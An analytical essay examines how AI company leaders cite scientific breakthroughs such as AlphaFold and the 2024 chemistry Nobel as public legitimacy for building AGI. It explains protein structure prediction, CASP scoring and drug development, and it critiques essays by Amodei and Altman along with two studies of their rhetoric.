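# Scientific breakthroughs as public legitimacy for AGI development

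## What are narrow AI, general AI and public legitimacy?

Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other companies say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, or something very like it. People disagree about this aim, and its supporters often defend it by pointing to science. AI systems have predicted the shapes of proteins and helped control fusion experiments, and their makers hope later systems will help cure diseases. The science case is the argument that such gains justify developing general AI.

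One difficulty with using scientific breakthroughs to justify AGI development is that the best-known ones came from systems that do one job, while AGI would do nearly every job. How much that matters depends partly on definitions, which are less clear than one might expect, and partly on what a system such as DeepMind's protein predictor AlphaFold does.

### Narrow AI, general-purpose AI and AGI

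Narrow AI, such as a chess engine or AlphaFold, does one kind of task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 participants discussed in May 2026, gives self-driving cars as an example of narrow AI and excludes them from its scope. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide range of tasks or that people can adapt to do so. These include chatbots and models that handle images, audio or robotic actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which independent experts wrote for policymakers, uses nearly the same definition.

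General-purpose AI exists, and millions of people use it, but researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI. OpenAI's mission statement defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described it as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It proposes to measure this with the kinds of cognitive test psychologists give people, scored from 0 to 100%. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which collects definitions going back to 1997, press reports in December 2024 suggested that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion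 in profits.

AlphaFold would fail all of these tests. It does its one task, predicting protein structures, better than any person could, but it cannot read a sentence or do most jobs.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to Hassabis's definition of AGI on the grounds that human abilities are not general and that "cognitive tasks" seems to exclude physical ones such as walking. It also argues that no system with finite resources could achieve both the breadth and the high performance that Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework requires. It favors measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

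More evidence about what AI can do may not settle whether it counts as AGI. In 2023, a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence. "Levels of AGI" put frontier language models at its first level of AGI, "Emerging AGI", and *Definitional alignment* held that no public system had yet reached the "Competent" level, which matches most older uses of the term. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), however, cites Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, among those who speculate that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI. It also points out that many definitions come from companies that sell the models. This is a fair reason for caution when a company says what AGI will bring, since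 the company may also be deciding what the term covers.

Superintelligence goes beyond general AI and far exceeds people across most intellectual work. One older definition in the 2025 collection, labeled "AI+", requires only that a system be more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

### Legitimacy

The sociologist Mark Suchman, in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), defined legitimacy as a general perception that what an organisation does is desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of the society around it. Most later work on organisations repeats this definition. Legitimacy differs from both legality and popularity. An organisation can remain legitimate even if particular people dislike it and it sometimes acts against their interests. Suchman distinguished three kinds of legitimacy.

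Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest. A student whose chatbot saves her hours of work each week has a reason to want its maker to keep operating, whatever she thinks of the maker's long-term plans.

An organisation has moral legitimacy when people judge that it is doing the right thing, whether or not they benefit. In July 2022 DeepMind released predicted structures for nearly all the proteins scientists had catalogued. Someone who will never look at a protein structure can still think that was a good thing to do. Scholars usually regard moral legitimacy as harder to manipulate than pragmatic legitimacy, though an organisation can fake good motives.

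Cognitive legitimacy is the least visible of the three. The management scholars Reinecke and Bommel explain that it comes from taken-for-granted assumptions that people use to sort an organisation into a class they already know. For example, AI companies are called "labs", so people group a firm with billions in revenue with university chemistry departments, and few question whether it belongs there.

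The argument that AGI will bring scientific breakthroughs draws on all three kinds of legitimacy, most openly the moral kind, since few people dispute that curing disease is good. The promise of a cure for one's own illness is a pragmatic appeal. Nobel-winning research, such as the AlphaFold work honoured by the 2024 chemistry prize, makes it seem natural to call AI companies "labs".

### Proteins and their shapes

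A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that a cell strings together in the order its genes specify. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, and *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that the protein cannot do its work without that shape. Insulin, antibodies and the enzymes that run a cell's chemistry are all proteins. A protein's structure is the position of its atoms in space. Biologists want to know it because it helps them work out what the protein does, what a mutation might break, and where a drug could attach.

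For a long time the only reliable way to get a protein's structure was to measure it, for instance by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein. One structure could take months or years. After decades of this work, the measured structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*.

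There was reason to think a computer could do better, because Christian Anfinsen had argued in his 1972 Nobel lecture that a protein's amino acid sequence should fully determine its shape. But DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the company's announcement of its result, cites the biologist Cyrus Levinthal's estimate that a typical protein could take 10<sup>300</sup> shapes, too many to try one by one in the age of the universe.

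### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough, avoids the search by learning from proteins with known shapes. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the process in detail.

The user has to supply only the amino-acid sequence. The software then searches large databases, one of which covers about 2.2 billion sequences, for related proteins and lines their sequences up in a multiple sequence alignment. The alignment gives clues about the protein's shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes too, so positions that vary together over evolutionary time are probably neighbours. If someone has already measured the structure of a related protein, the software can also use that structure as a template.

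A neural network then works on two tables. One holds the alignment, and the other stores the network's current estimate of how each pair of amino acids in the chain relates in space. The tables update each other over 48 successive blocks. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so the network adjusts the pair entries in groups of three to keep them consistent.

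A second part of the network then turns the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a free-floating rigid piece, starts with all of them at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place before setting the angles of the side chains. The whole network then runs again with its previous answer as an extra input. Proteins vary a lot in how much of this processing they need. Jumper and colleagues found that the bacterial protein LmrP reached its final shape within the first few layers, while ORF8, a small protein from the Covid-19 virus, needed nearly the full depth of the network.

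The program outputs the coordinates of every atom except the hydrogens, and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. *Evaluate outputs of nf-core/proteinfold*, a training guide from Australian BioCommons, gives the usual interpretation: above 90 is very high confidence, 70 to 90 is confident, 50 to 70 is low and under 50 is very low. Low scores often mark stretches that have no fixed shape. A separate score estimates how reliably the program has placed different parts of the protein relative to one another.

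The training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where experimental scientists deposit the structures they have solved. In its announcement, DeepMind said it trained on about 170,000 structures, the same figure it gave for the entire archive. The published method used only structures released by 30 April 2018, so the true number was probably somewhat lower. During training, the network predicts a structure, and the training program measures how far the atoms are from their true positions and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error.

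To get more training data, the team then had the trained network predict structures for around 350,000 sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of three predicted examples for every real one. It also hid random parts of the alignments and made the network fill them in, a technique from language modelling. Training took about a week and a half on hardware that DeepMind called relatively modest. The expensive input was the archive of real structures, which other people had spent decades filling.

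### How CASP scores predictions

CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, tests predictions on unpublished structures, because anyone can claim to predict a structure that is already public. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have collected proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved or are about to solve. Teams get the sequences and typically have three weeks to send in their models. Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental results.

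The main yardstick is the global distance test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. As the review *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction* sets out, assessors look at one particular carbon atom in each amino acid and ask what percentage of these atoms lies within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 across). The score is the average:

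GDT = (P<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub> + P<sub>4</sub> + P<sub>8</sub>) / 4

If a model puts 80% of the atoms within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 96% within 4 and 98% within 8, it scores 91.

A score above about 50 usually means the overall fold is right. A score of about 90, rather than 100, counts as comparable to experiment because experiments have errors too. In *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organisers' overview of the 2020 round, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) found that some of the remaining disagreement between prediction and experiment probably came from the experiments. For one difficult protein, the best computed models fitted the raw measurements better than the experimental structure did.

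AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 in that round, and 87.0 on the hardest category, where no similar structure was available to copy from. It scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the 96 targets, and at least one other group did better on only four. Jumper and colleagues report that its typical error in the protein's backbone, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein, was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the runner-up.

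AlphaFold 2's result was remarkable, and outside assessors judged it on proteins whose structures had not been published. The claim that AI had "solved protein folding" is still too broad. CASP's organisers called the problem largely solved "for single proteins" in their press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020). AlphaFold 2 also predicts a protein's final structure without explaining how the chain folds into it.

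### What AlphaFold does not predict

Many proteins work by moving, but AlphaFold mostly predicts one shape for each. A standard example is adenylate kinase, an enzyme that opens and closes as it works. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a 2026 review, reports that AlphaFold accurately predicts only the closed state. The newer AlphaFold 3, which also handles drugs, DNA and other molecules, has the same weakness. The protein cereblon is open when nothing is bound to it and closed when a drug is, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form in both cases, according to *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*, from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI).

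AlphaFold 2's predictions can mislead even when its confidence score is high. It gives the protein 4E-BP2 a helical shape with high confidence, but EMBL-EBI notes that in nature the protein takes that shape only when bound to its partner. The bound structure was in the training data. Researchers can sometimes get a second shape by changing the input sequence alignment, and *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports some successes but no general method. Accuracy also drops sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives.

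For medicine, the more important gap is in predicting how strongly a drug binds. Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a specific protein, and a chemist choosing between a hundred candidates wants to know which bind most tightly. CASP tested this in 2024 with compounds from industrial projects. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* (Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025) scored the entries by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the predicted ranking matches the measured one and 0 when the two are unrelated.

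The best entry reached 0.42. Because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect method would reach only about 0.73. Ignoring ties, the best method put two drugs in the right order about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and about 86% for a perfect method. The test covered only 140 binding strengths on two proteins, so the exact figure is not very reliable. Still, giving the teams the real structures did not improve their rankings, which suggests that better structure prediction alone would not close the gap.

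AlphaFold 3, which the assessors ran afterwards for comparison, predicted where a drug sits more accurately than any entrant, scoring 0.80 out of 1 against the best team's 0.69.

### From a protein to a medicine

Even if a later system could rank drug molecules perfectly, a medicine would still be years away, because most of the development time and most of the failures come after that step. The figures below are rounded, industry-wide rules of thumb. Individual drugs vary widely, and cancer drugs do worse than average.

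| Stage | What happens | Typical length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Researchers pick something in the body, usually a protein, whose activity they want to change | 3 to 5 years, together with the next stage | Varies widely |
| Molecule | Chemists find a compound that acts on the target and improve it | See above | Varies widely |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Researchers check for poisonous effects and work out a starting dose | 1 to 2 years | Varies widely |
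| Phase 1 | Tens of people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug to test safety and dose | 1 to 2 years | About half |
| Phase 2 | Up to a few hundred patients take it, in the first serious test of whether it works | 2 to 4 years | About 3 in 10 |
| Phase 3 | Hundreds or thousands of patients take part in a comparison with a placebo or existing treatment | 2 to 4 years | About 6 in 10 |
| Approval | A regulator reviews the evidence | About 1 year | About 9 in 10 |

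The last four shares multiply to about 0.08 (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9), so roughly one drug in twelve that enters human trials reaches the market. The whole path commonly takes ten to fifteen years.

Structure prediction helps mainly in the first two rows. Drugs fail at the highest rate in Phase 2, often because the drug acts on its target as intended but the target mattered less to the disease than researchers had thought, so patients do not get better. A more accurate protein structure does not show how much the target matters to the disease. Speeding up the early stages also has limited effect. Outside emergencies and special fast-track schemes, a molecule that enters Phase 1 in 2026 and takes the shortest time in every later row would reach patients in about 2032.

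## How do AI companies use scientific results to argue for general AI?

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and its leaders see scientific progress as one of the main benefits. In 2023 the company wrote that AGI could help by "aiding in the discovery of new scientific knowledge". Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in February 2025 that with AGI "scientific progress will likely be much faster than it is today", and that this effect might surpass all the others. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) collects these and many similar statements. Google DeepMind has given science a more central place. For years it described its aim as solving intelligence in order to advance science and benefit humanity. Hassabis said in June 2025 that AGI could solve "root-node problems", whose solutions open the way to many others. His examples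 were diseases, longer lives and new sources of energy.

These statements promise benefits but give little reason to expect them. The reasons appear in essays, manifestos and investor pitches, where company leaders and their backers use five different arguments:

- AlphaFold worked, so more AI systems will produce results like it (proof of concept).
- General AI would amount to many AlphaFolds, or many scientists, working at once (scaling up).
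- People will die of curable diseases if AI arrives later than it could have (cost of delay).
- The gains will be large enough to make up for the harms (compensation).
- The company has shown that the public can rely on it to build the technology well (trust in the developer).

People often run these together, but each one depends on different facts, and someone could accept one and reject the rest.

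### Amodei's "compressed 21st century"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote the longest and most careful version of the scientific case for general AI in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which he published for general readers on his personal website in October 2024.

Amodei assumes, without arguing for it, that general AI will arrive fairly soon, and asks what the following five to ten years would bring. By "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work on its own for days or weeks and direct people and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each thinking at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

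How much faster would science go with such a thing? Amodei rejects the idea that the world would change within days, and also the idea that superhuman intelligence would add very little. To get an answer in between, he borrows the notion of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In the same way, extra intelligence does little good where something else is in short supply, and he lists five things that might be:

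- Speed. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Complexity. Nobody can predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies pulling on one another by gravity, very far ahead.
- People. Laws, habits and governments slow things down, sometimes for good reasons.
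- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light.

He thinks intelligence would find ways around most of these limits over time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, but not around physical laws.

Amodei then has to show that a lack of intelligence is what limits progress in biology. He estimates that the field has about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of its progress. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He believes that a shortage of talent holds such discoveries back, because the same people often make several of them and many came out of small projects that nobody expected much from. Some could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he writes, but took another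 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Since most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, a country of geniuses could work on many at the same time.

If powerful AI sped up major discoveries tenfold, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century". He does not predict a hundredfold speed-up, because some experiments must be done in sequence and cannot be hurried. Even so, he lists as likely results the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, and a human lifespan of 150 years.

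Clinical trials seem an obvious obstacle because they take years. Amodei argues that they are slow mostly because most drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a large study. The mRNA vaccines against Covid worked very well and won approval in nine months. He is right that large effects are quicker to detect, but the vaccines are a favourable example because governments had paid in advance and the virus was so common that the trials quickly recorded enough infections to compare the two groups. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would have to wait years for people in the untreated group to fall ill, however good the drug was.

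Most of the forecast rests on the tenfold speed-up, which Amodei calls a guess. His evidence for it is suggestive at best. People remember the scrappy projects that succeeded and forget the ones that failed, which makes such projects look more productive than they are. The CRISPR example is also less clear than he suggests. Researchers noticed the repeated stretches of DNA in 1987, but no experiment showed that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007. Part of the 25 years was therefore spent waiting for experimental results, though cleverer researchers might have run the experiments sooner.

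AlphaFold supports only one step in Amodei's argument. He writes that its success, after decades of modelling based on physics, is "a proof of principle (albeit with a narrow tool in a narrow domain)". In the brackets, he acknowledges the main weakness of this proof-of-concept argument. It holds only if AlphaFold's success comes from something that other AI systems share, and if the open problems in biology resemble the prediction of protein structures. Amodei defends neither point at length.

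AlphaFold is also an odd example for him to choose, because it is a tool for analysing data and he insists that he is not talking about AI of that kind. He means a "virtual biologist" that plans experiments, has people or robots carry them out, and invents new methods. AlphaFold needed the archive of structures that experimenters had already built up. By his own list of limits, intelligence would help less in a field without such an archive.

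A footnote in the essay contains a better link between AlphaFold and general AI. Among the discoveries that powerful AI might make, Amodei lists better tools of the AlphaFold kind, with a general system "speeding up our ability to make specialized AI computational biology tools". In this version of the scaling-up argument, general AI would help build narrow AI, so AlphaFold need not be evidence of general ability. The argument depends instead on whether a general system could do what AlphaFold's designers did, and whether laboratories could supply enough data for each new tool. AlphaFold is not evidence that a general system could design such tools, because people designed it.

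### Altman's "The Intelligence Age"

Altman had published *The Intelligence Age* a few weeks earlier, on 23 September 2024. Like Amodei's essay, it appeared on a personal website and was written for the public, but it is about a tenth as long. Altman uses the progress of AI itself as evidence and does not mention AlphaFold or any other discovery made by AI.

Sam Altman reasons that people today can do more than their ancestors because each generation inherits better tools, and that AI is the next tool. He argues that deep learning, the method behind both AlphaFold and chatbots, works and gets predictably better with more computing power and data. He therefore expects companies to keep adding both, and AI to improve until it helps build its own successors and make scientific progress "across the board". He says superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", and that triumphs such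 as fixing the climate and discovering all of physics will eventually become commonplace.

Altman also concludes that unless people build enough chips and power supply, AI will be scarce, nations will fight over it and mainly the rich will use it. A year later he speculated that 10 gigawatts of computing power might let AI find a cure for cancer.

In their essays, Amodei and Altman disagree about the limits of intelligence. Amodei uses physics as his example of a field where more intelligence may not help much, because physicists lack data from particle accelerators. Altman lists "the discovery of all of physics" among coming triumphs without discussing where the data would come from. His scaling argument rests on the large assumption that a system that gets steadily better at learning from existing data will also get better at discovering things that are not in any existing data. He offers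 no separate argument for this assumption.

*The Intelligence Age* also contains the clearest short statement of the compensation argument. Altman concedes that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", but writes that "the upside is so tremendous that we owe it to ourselves, and the future" to work out how to manage the risks. This argument works only if the gains are large, likely, and shared by the people who bear the harms. A cure in 2040 would do little for a translator who loses her job in 2027 and never falls ill. On jobs, Altman responds that most will change slowly and that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.

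He also assumes that the gains and the harms must come together. If specialised systems could deliver many of the cures at lower risk, a tremendous upside would be a reason to build those instead. The essay does not discuss this possibility.

### Delay and trust

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm backs technology companies, argues bluntly against delaying AI in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", written for the general public. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes him as writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that it is a form of murder to let people die by preventing an AI that could have saved them. Andreessen's examples of deaths that AI could prevent include those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.

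Andreessen's argument that slowing AI would lead to preventable deaths assumes that life-saving systems would arrive and work, that building them faster would not cause more deaths than it prevented, and that a slowdown would hold back those particular systems. The last assumption may not hold for self-driving cars, one of his own examples. They are narrow AI, so a government could leave them alone while it slowed the training of general models.

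In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei estimates that each year of powerful AI would bring roughly ten years of ordinary medical progress. Delay would therefore mean forgoing a lot of progress, but he does not make that argument in the essay. He calls AI's risks the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future, which is a reason to address them but not obviously a reason to hurry.

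Of the five arguments, the one about trust in the developer has the most to do with legitimacy, and leaders make it to investors as well as to the public. On 10 November 2026, shortly before its planned Nasdaq listing, Anthropic released a 42-minute video for prospective shareholders. In it, Amodei said that the company that "gets the risks right" will also have "the license to operate", according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. He was presenting public acceptance to investors as a business asset that Anthropic means to earn.

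Anthropic did not make AlphaFold, so Amodei offers the company's handling of risk as its credential. Google DeepMind did make it, and NDTV reports that Hassabis cites it as proof that AI can radically speed up biology. That claim can easily lead to the view that the people who made AlphaFold are the right people to make AGI. Making a good tool for biologists and giving away its predictions shows skill and some generosity, but it is much weaker evidence of how a company would behave if caution with a general system meant losing customers to a rival. Amodei's argument has a different weakness, because outsiders cannot easily check whether a company is handling the risks well until something goes wrong.

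In the same video, Amodei made the boldest promise of cures so far, saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". The date is consistent with *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he thought an aggressive timeline could bring his whole list about by 2031 to 2036, but the claim is stronger. In 2024 he expected some rare and difficult cancers to persist, thought that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse, and put heart disease under "improved treatment". He also counted the time only from the arrival of powerful AI. The sentence that the press quoted in 2026 omits nearly all of these qualifications, though he did add that the "age of miracles" would come "if we do this right".

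### Two studies of the rhetoric

Two researchers have studied how these texts persuade. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, analyzed only two of them, *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace*. He used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a writer's choice of words and structure makes some arrangements seem natural and others unthinkable. He examined each essay separately, then looked for what they shared despite their different lengths and tones.

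He found that Altman and Amodei argue in similar ways. Both distance themselves from hype and then make enormous predictions. Amodei says he has written little about AI's benefits partly because he didn't want to sound like a propagandist or a prophet, and then forecasts the end of most disease. Both also present AGI as the next step in history. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age and then writes of "the path to the Intelligence Age", which makes AGI seem inevitable rather than something companies choose to build. Finally, both mention a risk and move quickly to reassurance, as when Altman acknowledges that AI will change jobs and then says nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.

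The last rhetorical move Barkett identifies bears most on legitimacy. Both leaders write as "we", which sometimes means the company and sometimes humanity, and describe a future that only an AI developer could bring about. Neither writes about his company as a business with investors and competitors. Readers are left to conclude that such companies are necessary, though neither leader says so.

Altman and Amodei lead rival companies and have good reasons to sound different. Barkett concludes that they sound alike partly because of the position their companies share, not only because of personal style. He allows that imitation and market pressure may also play a part.

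Barkett's claim that Amodei treats AI development as inevitable is well supported, since Amodei writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable". Barkett is less convincing when he says that concessions don't affect the argument in either essay. That is roughly true of Altman's essay, but Amodei predicts a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one because of the limits he lists. Barkett also counts two mentions of Anthropic in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which has at least four, and this slightly weakens his point that Amodei keeps the company in the background.

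A bigger problem is that Barkett had nothing to compare the essays with. He suggests extending the study to Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It would be just as useful to try the method on a fundraising letter from a cancer charity. If the same four moves turned up there, they would be habits of hopeful writing in general, not distinctive of AI companies.

Belsunces Gonçalves used more texts and a looser method. He drew on essays, interviews, manifestos and company documents by prominent people in the AGI debate, but gave no rule for choosing them. He sorted what these texts left uncertain into nine kinds. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

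His main idea is "deep hype", which can sustain attention and investment for years because it promises an undefined technology at an undefined date. Ordinary hype collapses when a product comes out and disappoints people. Amodei's 2024 forecast fits the idea of deep hype well, because its five to ten years begin only when powerful AI exists, and people can argue indefinitely about whether it does. His 2026 forecast fits badly, because anyone will be able to check in November 2036 whether cancer and Alzheimer's are relics of the past.

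It is also hard to see what a company leader could say that would count against the idea of deep hype. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that hopeful statements about AGI add to the hype, and that frightening ones do too, because they present technology leaders as guardians of humanity. He even counts the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants governments to shut AI development down, as part of the same broad political movement as Andreessen.

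Neither study can establish why the leaders wrote what they wrote, because a true believer and a cynical fundraiser could publish the same sentence. Telling them apart would take other evidence, such as private messages that match or contradict the public ones, or decisions in which a company gave up revenue for its stated aims. The studies also cannot show whether the rhetoric works, because neither researcher studied readers. Barkett accepts both limits and writes that Amodei's way of disowning hype before engaging in it "is not evidence of bad faith". Belsunces Gonçalves is less cautious. He writes that the ambiguity about AGI's value "is no accident", a claim about intention that his material cannot support.

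### Are the leaders sincere?

After the November video, the former German health minister Karl Lauterbach said it was unclear whether people like Amodei know so little about medicine or are deliberately misleading the public, as Guzmán reported in *CEO de Anthropic lanza ambiciosa predicción*. Ignorance is a weak explanation, because Amodei used to work in biology and neuroscience and his 2024 essay discusses the main obstacles in some detail. A charge of deception would need evidence that he privately believes something else, and nobody has produced any. Lauterbach leaves out the possibility that Amodei knows the field, means what he says and is far too optimistic.

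There is decent evidence that Dario Amodei means his forecast. He has made similar ones since 2024, and Anthropic has spent money on them. Kalinic reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* that the company has bought several biotech start-ups and begun its own drug discovery work.

Amodei also talks a great deal about what could go wrong. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay about AI's risks, uses the same definition of powerful AI as *Machines of Loving Grace*, so the system that might cure cancer is also the one that worries him. He has also warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. In November 2025, he agreed with a television interviewer that AI development is an experiment, according to the transcript in CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*. Altman warned US senators about the dangers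 of AGI in May 2023.

Sceptics reply that warnings are good advertising, because a dangerous technology sounds like a powerful one. Some evidence supports this. CBS News noted that Anthropic's openness about risk did not seem to have hurt its bottom line, and in the November video Amodei presented careful handling of risk as a reason to invest. But not everyone in the industry thinks the warnings are good for business. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained that the warnings had fed a public backlash, particularly against data centres, and urged Amodei to be a more positive advocate for his own industry.

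In his answer to Baker, Amodei wrote that his messages had been "about equally balanced between risks and benefits", and that the public did not trust companies, governments or the technology industry. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Kalinic reports that he also said that claiming AI will cure cancer is "more a cliché than it is inspiring", and that most people find it deceptive. He thought only an actual cure would change their minds. Fidji Simo, an adviser to OpenAI, supported him and complained that people often assume smarter models will lead directly to cures.

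In the same post, according to *Кризис доверия к ИИ исправит создание лекарства от рака, заявили в Anthropic* (2026) in the Russian magazine Профиль, Amodei said that he did not want to make empty promises before Anthropic had achieved something real. Less than three months later he told investors who were deciding whether to buy shares that four of the world's worst groups of diseases would be gone within ten years. He may well have been sincere both times, but he made this promise to investors after giving the public a good reason to wait for results.

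## What did the 2024 chemistry Nobel Prize reward, and how was it used?

AI company leaders benefit when people believe that AI will cure diseases. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences has no such interest. Its 2024 chemistry Nobel is therefore probably the best outside endorsement that supporters of the science case can cite, though it covers less than they sometimes suggest.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced the prize on 9 October 2024 in *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures*. Half went to David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington, "for computational protein design". Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the other half "for protein structure prediction". Jumper had led the AlphaFold team.

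Baker works on the reverse of AlphaFold's problem, choosing a shape and looking for an amino acid sequence that will fold into it. In 2003 his group designed Top7, a protein with a fold nobody had seen in nature. They made it in the laboratory, and its measured structure closely matched the design. The group's software, Rosetta, used no deep learning at the time. It tried many arrangements and kept those with the lowest energy, which it estimated from physics and the statistics of known proteins. Baker's group has since taken up deep learning, but the award was not purely for AI.

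In honouring AlphaFold 2, the Academy cited the system's predictions for virtually all of the 200 million known proteins, its more than two million users in 190 countries, and its use in work on antibiotic resistance and on enzymes that break down plastic. The Academy named no medicine that came from AlphaFold, and mentioned pharmaceuticals and vaccines only as uses for Baker's designed proteins. South Korea had approved one such vaccine in 2022, for Covid-19, built on a designed protein particle from the University of Washington.

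The Academy's announcement did not mention AGI, and it named Google DeepMind only as the employer of two of the winners. The Academy wrote that predicting and designing proteins "confers the greatest benefit to humankind", but the phrase comes from Alfred Nobel's will, which sets that test for every prize. The Academy was judging work that the three men had already done, so it did not have to decide whether similar methods would succeed elsewhere or whether any company should build AGI.

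### The physics prize and Hinton's warning

A day earlier, the Academy had given the physics prize to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for discoveries that made machine learning with artificial neural networks possible. Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors protein design and modeling* (2024) noted that Hassabis and Jumper had used the same kind of method to predict protein structures.

The physics prize is arguably more useful than the chemistry prize for making a case for general AI from narrow results, because it honoured neural networks, which underlie chatbots and image generators as well as AlphaFold. But a method with very broad uses can still produce systems that each do one thing.

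Hinton used the occasion to warn about AI. On the day of the announcement, he spoke to reporters by telephone, compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, and said he expected it to bring much better health care. He also said that people have no experience of living with things smarter than themselves, and that he worried about such systems getting out of control. At the Nobel banquet in December, he added that companies chasing short-term profits would not make safety their top priority.

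Hinton therefore accepted much of what AI companies promise about medicine but still thought their work was dangerous. Hassabis partly agrees. In his Nobel lecture that December, he said a technology as transformative as AGI "requires exceptional care and foresight". They differ mostly over whether competing companies will take that care. A Nobel Prize does not make either man right about this, because the Academy honoured Hinton for his research on neural networks and Hassabis for his research on proteins.

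### What AlphaFold owed to public science

DeepMind designed AlphaFold 2, but it relied on data, ideas and a test that publicly funded scientists had built up over half a century. Hassabis acknowledged much of this in his lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024). He called the Protein Data Bank, with its roughly 170,000 structures, "an incredible resource", and he thanked experimental biologists, the organisers of CASP and EMBL-EBI, which hosts AlphaFold's predictions.

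The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures. According to RCSB PDB's *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024), more than 60,000 scientists have since deposited data in it. Staff check each entry, and anyone may use the archive for free and for any purpose. Its managers have estimated that an average structure costs about $100,000 to produce. At that price, remaking 170,000 of them would cost about $17 billion. DeepMind paid nothing for them, and neither did Baker, whose design methods also drew on the archive.

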